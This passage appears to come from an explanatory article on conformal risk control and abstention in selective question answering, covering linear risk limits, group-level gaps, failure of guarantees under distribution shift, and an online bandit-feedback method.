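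Conformal risk control extends the idea from missed answers to other losses, if the loss only rises or only falls as the threshold increases. The error rate among released answers can do both. If a model's most confident answer is wrong and the next nine are right, releasing one answer gives an error rate of 100% and releasing ten gives 10%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* rewrites the target as a linear condition. For a 5% limit, each wrong answer released adds 0.95 to a total, each right answer released subtracts 0.05, and an abstention adds nothing. If the expected total is zero or less, at most 5% of released answers are wrong.

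Guarantees of this kind hold on average over all questions. A system could meet a 5% error limit while getting 1% of common questions wrong and 41% of a rarer type that makes up a tenth of the questions it answers. Group-conditional methods try to control the risk within each group, but they need enough labelled examples from every group.

#### When the questions change

All these limits can fail when future questions differ from the labelled ones. In Karim and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-3B was wrong on 80% of 800 KEY1 prompts with 256 tokens of filler, which gives an upper limit of about 82% on its error rate. With 512 tokens, it was wrong every time. The calculation was correct, but it applied only to the shorter prompts. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* tunes its threshold on held-out data in a similar way and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee,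 for instance under distribution shift.

Some methods do not assume that questions keep coming from one distribution. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses incoming feedback to adjust the decision to answer. It treats the problem as a bandit, a sequence of choices in which the system gets feedback only on the option it chose, and converts known limits on a bandit algorithm's losses into a limit on selective risk. This limit applies to a whole run of questions, so it allows a burst of errors just after the distribution changes. The method also needs someone to keep reporting which answers were wrong.
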